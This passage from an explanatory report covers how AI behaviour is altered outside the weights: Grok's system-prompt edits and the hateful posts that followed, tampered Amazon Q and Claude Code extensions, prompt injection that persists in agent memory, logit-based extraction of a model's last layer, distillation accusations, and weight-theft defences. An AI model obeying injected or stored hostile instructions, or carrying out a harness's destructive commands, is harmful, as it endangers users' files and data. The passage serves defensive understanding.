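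Customers can also take their examples to a company that fine-tunes open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a service much like OpenAI's, in which the customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of examples. But Crusoe, a cloud computing company, returns the finished weights in the safetensors format, so the customer can run them on Crusoe's servers or download them and run them anywhere. This suits a business that wants to keep its model after a supplier retires the original. Crusoe could screen the examples and test the result, but it loses control of the model once the customer has downloaded the weights.

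## System prompts and agent software: Grok and coding agents

A company that runs a closed model can change its answers without fine-tuning it, by editing the text that the model reads before each reply. This takes almost no work and doesn't change the weights. People who run coding agents on their own computers can make similar changes, and so can anyone who slips text or code into the agent's files.

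### How the text a model reads is put together

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. For each reply, the harness builds one long text and the model reads it from the beginning. The text usually starts with the system prompt, followed by saved notes about the user, documents or search results that the harness has fetched, the conversation so far and the latest message. The model then computes

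P(reply | S, M, R, U; θ)

The probability of each possible reply depends on the system prompt S, the memory M, the retrieved material R, the user's messages U and the weights θ. Fine-tuning changes θ, while editing S, M or R changes the probabilities without changing θ. An edit takes effect the next time the harness includes it in the model's input.

The system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok varies with the chatbot's settings. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the templates that xAI published in May 2025. They include a passage about searching the web unless the operator has switched search off, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations only if memory is on. Two people using the same weights on the same day can therefore get answers based on different instructions.

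### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt. It told the chatbot to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to The Decoder (2025), the line was among Grok's search instructions, so it affected which sources Grok relied on.

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. Outsiders could confirm that the line existed because xAI let users read the prompt, but they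 had to rely on Babuschkin's account of who had added it and why.

When *Fortune* asked Grok the question for Nolan's article, Grok answered that Musk does amplify disinformation. The line in the system prompt had suppressed this answer for a while without removing anything the model had learned.

The second episode began on 14 May. Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and engaged in Holocaust denial, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

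xAI said the change had bypassed its review process but did not disclose who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports. Anyone could see the posts and, later, the published prompts. Nobody outside xAI could check how a single person had got past the review, or whether the new rules would prevent it from happening again.

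### Grok in July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the published prompt again. It added instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) and to assume that some information from the media is biased (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and once called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims that day.

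A few days later, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. xAI said that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had accidentally restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI's staff ran experiments, including ablations, which presumably meant removing lines from the prompt to see which ones mattered, and blamed three instructions. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", the second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

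The explanation describes a plausible mechanism. Grok reads the earlier posts in a thread before it replies, so an instruction to match their tone gives those posts more influence. If Grok answers a hateful post with another, its answer joins the thread and makes the next hateful reply more likely. According to xAI's statement, excerpted in Willison (2025), the lines reinforced any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread.

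But this doesn't explain all of the posts, because Engadget reports that some contained unprompted Nazi references. The directive about political incorrectness may also have contributed. On 15 July, however, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, and press accounts of that change don't mention a second incident. If there wasn't one, the directive wasn't enough to cause the behaviour by itself.

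xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, and it published the new prompt. It edited the prompt again when the newly released Grok 4 began looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 had also searched the web when somebody asked for its last name, found the "MechaHitler" meme and given that as the answer. In that case nobody had changed the weights or the system prompt. The retrieved material had changed, and part of it was publicity about Grok's own earlier posts.

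### What outsiders could test

Because xAI had published Grok's prompts, the *New York Times* could test how they changed its answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the experiment. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through xAI's paid interface for programmers, each time adding one of xAI's past prompts. If xAI served the same model throughout, any consistent difference between the answers came from the prompt.

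Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 when it ran with the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, according to the newspaper's results quoted in FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right, as Musk wanted, on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. An operator can shift many answers with a sentence or two, but the model's training still determines how it applies those instructions to each subject, and the result can surprise the operator.

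Businesses could buy a version of Grok without xAI's system prompt, and it answered the same questions much more neutrally than the public version did. This is good evidence that the public version's slant came largely from the prompt.

An exchange on X suggests that an owner can intervene directly in a chatbot's answers. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). But chatbots can give different answers to the same question without any intervention, and one question is weaker evidence than the newspaper's test.

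The newspaper's method depends on the accuracy of the published record. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, never appears in the history of xAI's published prompts. He attributes such gaps to xAI updating the public copy by hand. Anyone who rebuilt the Grok of 8 July from that copy would be missing a line that xAI considers important.

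Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable way to learn it. Willison describes a user who asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, and was refused. This looked like secrecy at first, but he later added that it could be a display fault. In another exchange, Grok 4 Heavy seemed to print its prompt, but Willison says it may have found the ordinary version's prompt through a search, and he concluded that it was impossible to tell.

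### What the user of a coding agent controls

Everything that determined Grok's behaviour on X was on servers that xAI controlled. A coding agent is split between a model that runs on the provider's servers and a harness that runs on the programmer's own computer, where it lets the model read files, edit them and run commands.

| Part | Usual location | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Harness program | User's computer | Which tools the agent has and how its prompts are built |
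| Settings | User's computer | Which commands it may run without asking |
| Instruction files | The project's folder | Every session in that project, including colleagues' sessions if they share the folder |
| Stored memory | User's computer | Later sessions |
| Extensions | User's computer | Anything the user's own account can do |
| Weights | Provider's servers | Every customer |
| Provider's filters | Provider's servers | Every customer |

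The user can read and change everything in the first five rows. This is usually useful because a programmer can tell the agent which style a project follows or forbid it to touch certain files. But it also means the agent's permissions are only as secure as the computer. Someone who alters the harness can let the agent delete files without asking first, and can do so without the model's developer knowing.

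### The altered Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. In July 2025, an outsider added malicious code to its official version. Amazon's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the system for building the extension held an access token with too many permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public source, and an automatic process included it in version 1.84.0.

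Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes the added prompt as commands intended to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker didn't need access to the model, because a capable model would become dangerous if its harness gave it destructive instructions and permission to carry them out.

AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' machines. Amazon's own safeguards had already failed. In its first notice, AWS described an "attempted" code change and said it had not affected any users. In an updated notice two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the code with the extension.

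AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean one. It couldn't remove the code from computers that already had the withdrawn version, so it asked those users to update. AWS had less control than xAI had over Grok, but more than a publisher of open weights has, since most people who install an extension will accept an update to it.

### Claude Code's exposed source and its altered copies

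In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of the harness for its coding agent, Claude Code. Companies usually compress such code before release, which makes it hard to read. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that connects the compressed code to the original. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic confirmed the exposure, blamed human error in packaging and said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials.

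The files included the client program but neither the model's weights nor users' data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026). Readers could study how the program built its prompts, stored memories and applied its security checks, and could more easily change their own copies. The files did not let them change Anthropic's servers or anyone else's installation, although knowing how the checks work could help an attacker look for flaws in them.

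*Inside Claude Code* reports that people had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic withdrew the version. According to NDTV, the same mistake had exposed an early version in February 2025. Like open weights, published source code can't be recalled. But it loses value faster than weights do, because Anthropic can rewrite the harness and stop its servers from accepting old versions.

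Attackers had altered Claude Code without the leak. In October 2025, the security company Safety found a package on npm, the registry from which many programmers install software, that contained all of the real Claude Code plus three extra files. These files intercepted the user's prompts, conversations and login details, according to MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025). The altered agent worked normally, so users had no reason to suspect it from its behaviour. People had downloaded the package 435 times before npm removed it, compared with more than five million downloads a week for the real one.

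In a more serious case, on 29 October 2026, someone placed an altered version of the Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX. It was available for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the contents, of settings that looked like passwords or access keys, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

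Cursor said that on most machines a key step would have failed because it needed administrator rights. Still, the extension could do a great deal without the model, and no change Anthropic made to the weights could have affected that. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, warns that replacing the extension with a clean version doesn't remove access the attacker has already gained.

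### How hostile text stays in memory

An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour with ordinary text, as in the EchoLeak email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A coding agent reads a lot of text that strangers wrote, including web pages, error reports and code, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell information from instructions.

AWS has acknowledged such weaknesses in its own tools. Its *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes cases in which hostile text in a file could get an agent to run commands without asking the user, if the user had a chat open and the agent read the file. Invisible characters could hide some of the text from anyone viewing the file. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in which commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically once the user opened the project and agreed to trust it, so an attack didn't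 depend on the model following hostile text.

An injected instruction outlasts the session if the agent saves it. For example, an agent might read a web page that presents a hostile instruction as a project rule, and save the rule in its memory. In the next session, the rule appears among the user's own notes, even if the attacker has since deleted the page. The model has more reason to follow it there than on a stranger's web page. If the agent instead writes the rule into a team's shared instruction file, it will reach the agents of colleagues who never visited the page.

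The design of the memory affects how much damage a false note can do. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* (2026) describes how, according to the exposed source, Claude Code keeps a small index in the prompt at all times and fetches details from other files only when it needs them. A false entry in the index could influence every session, while one in a detail file would matter only when the agent fetched it. The program also treats its memories as hints to verify, and updates them only after an action succeeds. Verification should catch a false claim about where a file is. It would be less useful against a false preference, such as a note that the user wants all reports sent to a certain address, because the agent can check it only with the user.

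Persistence also makes an unreliable attack much more dangerous. If an agent follows a hostile instruction 2% of the time and reads it once, the attacker has a 2% chance of success. If the same instruction is in the agent's memory for 100 sessions, and each session gives it an independent 2% chance, the chance that the agent follows it at least once is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Real sessions aren't independent, and a model that ignores a note once may keep ignoring it. But tests that expose an agent to hostile text in a single session tend to understate the risk from hostile text the agent saves.

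Removing a hostile note takes seconds and requires no retraining. Finding it is harder, because people seldom read their agents' memory files. The exposed code also included an unreleased feature that reorganises memory while the user is away. Such a feature might merge a hostile note with genuine ones and leave no trace of its origin.

### Reviewing and publishing prompts

A company can require a second person to approve each change to a system prompt, and have its servers reject any version without that approval. xAI had a review process in 2025, but by its own account reviewers missed the February change and somebody circumvented the process in May. If xAI's explanation of the July update is right, other code put old instructions back into use, and a reviewer who looked only at edits to the current prompt could have missed them. To catch them, the reviewer would have to examine the finished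 text that the model receives.

A company can also test the behaviour directly. The *New York Times* used 41 questions to compare prompts, and xAI could run a larger set automatically before every release. To catch a problem like the July episode, the set would have to include replies in hostile threads, because the instructions that xAI blamed made Grok imitate the posts around it.

Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for changes that the company missed or would prefer not to discuss. This worked well in February, when users found the line and xAI withdrew it, but only partly in July, because the published text was incomplete. Willison recommends that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would prevent honest mistakes, but readers would still have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use. A public template also omits each user's memories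 and the search results that the harness adds later, and publishing those would expose private data.

### Signed packages and checks on the server

Publishers can sign software packages as they can models, which would have helped in some of these incidents but not others. Amazon's own release process distributed the altered Q extension, so a signature added by that process would have been valid. Signing also would not have protected people who trusted the imitation package on npm, just as it would not have protected those who trusted "EleuterAI".

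Signing would have been most useful against the altered extension in Cursor's marketplace. According to iXBT, the attacker had gained access to the marketplace, and the package appeared under Anthropic's verified account. Verification shows only that the marketplace once checked who owned the account. If Cursor's editor had required a signature made with a key that only Anthropic held, access to the marketplace wouldn't have been enough.

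Checks on the provider's servers still apply no matter how much someone alters the harness. If the Amazon Q code had run, a model would have had to process its instructions before anything was deleted, giving Amazon a chance to block them.

But a server receives only what the harness sends. An altered harness can describe a customer's live database as a test copy, and the model can't check this independently. Malicious code in an extension can also bypass the model, as it did in Cursor's case. A user can limit both kinds of damage by running the agent under an account that can't delete backups or reach live systems, because the operating system and the cloud service enforce those limits whatever the prompt contains.

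## Closed models kept on company servers

An outsider can't edit a closed model while its weights stay on the developer's servers, but they may try to obtain a copy they can edit. They could question the model many times and train another model on its answers, or steal the weights. They could then fine-tune the copy or remove its refusals, as with any open-weight model, but the version the company's customers use would stay the same.

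### What a model's scores reveal

A language model picks each fragment of text it writes by scoring every fragment in its vocabulary. Some providers have let programmers see the highest scores, which help them judge how close the model came to writing something else. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these scores to recover exact information about the weights of models on OpenAI's servers.

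The scores come from the model's last layer. By that point the model has condensed the text so far into a fairly short list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer multiplies h by a grid of weights W to get a much longer list of scores z:

z = Wh

Suppose a toy model has three hidden numbers and a vocabulary of ten words. W then has ten rows and three columns, and every list of ten scores the model can produce is some mixture of those three columns. Somebody who has collected three sufficiently different answers can describe any further answer as a mixture of those three. The table shows the scores of the first four words in three complete answers, A, B and C, and part of a new one, D:

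| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Word 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Word 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Word 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | ? |

A + B − C is the only mixture of A, B and C that gives 3, 0 and 1 for the first three words. The same mixture gives the scores of the other seven words, so word 4 must score 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. If the hidden vector had four numbers, a fourth answer usually would not have been a mixture of the first three. An attacker can therefore find the vector's length by collecting answers until new ones are just mixtures of earlier ones.

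If the attacker arranges many answers as the columns of a grid Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. Q can't have more independent columns than the hidden vector has numbers, however many answers the attacker adds. Real scores contain rounding errors, so the team looked for the point where additional directions contributed almost nothing. They first tried this on six open models with known hidden sizes and got five right to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 of its hidden numbers.

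No provider they knew of returned every score. But some returned the top few and also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen fragments, a feature called logit bias. Together these features revealed enough to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the team tried the method on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
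|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The paper's text says that recovering the last layer worked for every model, but its table says the researchers did not carry this out on the last three, to protect the weights. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the hidden sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and soon put the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

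### How little of the model this recovers

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model, it would be a grid of 32,000 by 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total.

Even that part comes back scrambled. If G is any invertible grid of the right size, then

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so a model with the last layer WG and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores. The attacker recovers WG without knowing G. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to continue into the earlier layers, whose calculations aren't simple multiplications, and no immediate practical use for the layer they obtained. Nobody could run the model from it, let alone fine-tune it. The hidden size does give competitors a clue to how large the model is.

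OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. Providers can replace logit bias with a list of forbidden fragments, or refuse requests that use logit bias and ask for scores at the same time, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They can also add random noise to the scores, though this makes the scores less useful to everyone. Another proposal is to pad the last layer with fake dimensions. The researchers used this to make GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 hidden dimensions instead of 768.

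Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak can also help customers. The set of mixtures a model can produce works as a signature, so customers could notice if a provider quietly altered or replaced the model. Customers lose this check if the provider hides the scores to protect the model's last layer.

### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. The copier sends prompts to the model, known as the teacher, collects its answers and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. Training lowers the loss

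L = −Σ log P(next fragment of the teacher's answer | prompt and answer so far; φ)

where φ stands for the student's weights. If the student gives the teacher's next fragment a probability of 1%, that fragment adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, it adds only 0.7. This is ordinary fine-tuning with another model's answers as the examples, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a company copies a competitor's model against the terms of service.

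In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Anthropic put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fake accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. Many genuine customers would exceed that number, so the size of the campaign would be hard to see from any single account.

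If each answer had 1,000 tokens and the companies paid $15 per million tokens, the answers would have totaled 16 billion tokens and cost roughly $240,000. Training a student with 70 billion weights on those answers would cost about $9,300 more, at the chip speed and price assumed earlier for attacks on tamper-resistant models. The copier also needs a capable student to start with, and training one from scratch costs far more than buying the answers or training the student on them.

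### The American accusations of September 2026

The most detailed public accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to get round regional restrictions and avoid detection. They also say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the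 cost of the distilled data.

Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, though the dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have learned from without unauthorised access. These slips don't refute the main claim, but they suggest the lists of models need checking.

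The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle claims that one model was distilled from another. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between several means of access. Users had already posted a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. According to The Insider, an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. This is consistent with distillation, but a model could also learn the name from conversations with Claude that people have posted online. It also doesn't show that Fable was the source.

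ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) points out that Fable had been public for only 15 days when Moonshot released a preview of K3, and that some people doubted that large-scale distillation was possible in that time. Two weeks would be far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but it might be enough for a last round of fine-tuning. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also complained about the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The best evidence would be the account records, which belong to the American companies.

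The accused companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry added that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. That is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts and broke the terms of service, neither of which is needed to distil an openly licensed Chinese model.

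### What a distilled copy inherits

A student model learns only from the teacher's answers, not its weights, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that the teacher never displayed. If the copier asks mostly about programming, the student will improve at programming and may gain little in medicine. It can also pick up the teacher's style and name. A backdoor in the teacher probably wouldn't transfer unless some of the copier's prompts happened to contain the trigger.

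When someone copies a closed model by training another model on its answers, the refusals carry over only if that person keeps them in the training data. Someone who wants a less restricted copy can delete every refused request before training. The original model's refusals still offer some protection, because the copy can't learn a dangerous procedure from a model that declines to explain it, though the copy may have learned the procedure elsewhere. The provider's filters, monitoring and account bans stay on the provider's servers, so they don't apply to the copy.

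Distilling American models doesn't necessarily keep Chinese companies behind, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it means "they can never get ahead of us", AP reports. A model that learned only from one other model would probably remain behind it. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that combine the best abilities of several models, and those companies also train their models in other ways. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some benchmarks, although it remained behind Fable. It was also well behind the best American models in the simulated cyberattack that the British and American institutes ran in July, so if K3 did learn from Fable, it didn't acquire all of Fable's abilities.

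Distillation matters for modification mainly because the student model can have open weights. Kimi K3 does, so anyone with enough computing power can alter it. If the American account is right, some of a closed model's abilities are now in a file that people can edit, and Anthropic can't withdraw them.

### What providers can do about it

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the warning signs that the agencies recommend looking for, including accounts that run day and night without the breaks a human would take, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A legitimate business that processes documents automatically may show some of the same signs.

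Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. The agencies suggest that providers shorten the reasoning shown to suspected copiers, vary its style, or quietly send those customers' requests to a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers than they paid for without knowing why, and would have trouble proving it if the provider also hid the scores that identify a model. Reasoning that providers hide may still be exposed. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

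### How somebody could steal the weights

Somebody who stole the weights would get the whole model, including anything that had never appeared in its outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights, including stolen passwords, unknown software flaws, bribed employees and hardware altered before delivery. A company that blocked most of these could still lose the weights through one it had neglected.

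RAND also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The companies don't publicly claim to reach the top of this scale. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls and was mainly guarding against sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to level 3. Outsiders can't easily verify such a claim, since a company that published all its defences would help attackers.

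No developer of a leading closed model appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. The known leaks began with people who had legitimate access. Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers in 2023, and somebody soon posted the weights online. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice, and a state that had obtained a rival's best model would have good reason to keep quiet.

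### What level 5 would demand

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a company would have to do to reach level 5. They wrote this preliminary draft for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft would cut the company's most sensitive network off from the internet. The weights would stay on that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Computers in an enclave could run only software the company had tested and signed. Data sent between buildings would pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device wouldn't expose the data.

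The draft bans phones and other wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected rooms. Some of the shielding is meant to stop equipment from leaking information through its radio emissions. Employees would fall into five tiers of vetting, and two people would have to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. These rules would protect against secret changes to the weights as well as theft.

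The draft also requires AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside themselves and block access from the rest of the computer. Current chips don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and their makers' security claims don't cover attackers who can physically tamper with them.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and say that some of its requirements differ significantly from current practice. They doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. They also warn that training one model across several distant sites may become impractical.

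A public chatbot could not run on a network with no outside connections. The draft is meant mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, when doing so is worth more than selling access. It would therefore do more for the most advanced unreleased models than for models customers already use.

### Limiting the data that can leave

One requirement uses the sheer size of the weights against a thief. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a trillion bytes. The time needed to copy it out over a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, this is

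8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

At 1 megabyte a second, it is

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit the rate at which any data can leave a weight enclave. The limit would hold even if a thief controlled all the software inside the enclave and nobody had noticed the intrusion. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance to avoid attention would need almost four months to copy out the weights, and the model might be out of date by then.

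The limit delays a theft, so it helps only if the company eventually notices or the model soon loses its value. A thief can shorten the delay by storing the weights at lower precision. Halving the precision halves the time, usually with only a small loss of ability. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, which is one reason the draft has so many rules about buildings and staff.

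It also assumes that a model's useful output is much smaller than the model. This is plausible for internal use. At four bytes per token, one megabyte a second is about 250,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 5,000 people at 50 tokens a second each. A service answering a million people at once would need 200 megabytes a second, and a thief who could hide data in that traffic could copy out the trillion bytes in under an hour and a half. The company could still limit other connections from the machines that hold the weights.

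### What outside auditors can no longer see

Keeping the weights secret also makes a model harder for independent experts to examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only ask questions and read answers will miss important problems. Such auditors can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, so they can't judge how the model would behave without the filter. They are also likely to miss backdoors and other rare failures, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The experiment by Che and colleagues supports this argument, since tampering recovered more suppressed biology knowledge than prompts did.

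Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about the training data, the development process and the company's own tests. This would let auditors trace a fault to its cause and choose better tests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on audits that use only questions and answers. It treats this kind of access as the minimum because it provides concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Sending matched applications to a hiring system can reveal a great deal about whether it treats men and women differently, but finding out whether a model has hidden abilities requires access to its internals.

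Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the company's machines, including fine-tuning, but can't copy the weights. They also suggest secure rooms for the work, and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. The SL5 draft would make this arrangement more cumbersome. Auditors would have to work on the weights inside an enclave that runs only approved code, so they would presumably need the company they were auditing to approve their tools. They would also need an escort or the highest level of vetting to enter the protected rooms.

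In a 2026 report published by the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, Hurel and colleagues try to work out how much access is safe for each kind of test. Drawing on 39 experts, they list seven risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work is over. They rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from asking the model questions to using the company's computing infrastructure. A developer could use these ratings to let one auditor view the model's activations for two weeks and let another only ask it questions, instead of refusing both.

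The report proposes safeguards for each risk and assigns responsibility to the developer, the auditor or both. The safeguards follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. The report also calls for the industry to agree on common names for levels of access, shared standards for providing it securely, and a way to revise both as threats change. The severity ratings come from workshops and expert review, and the report calls them indicative, so they are better for planning an audit than for measuring how likely a leak is. Under this scheme, companies still decide who gets access.

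A company can change its model the day after an audit, even if the auditor had full access. Customers then have to trust the company's claim that they are using the model that passed, unless the servers have attested hardware that lets outsiders check what is running.

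## Servers that prove what they run: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system the company introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device sends a request to a server only after the server proves, through attestation, that it is running a software release from a public list.

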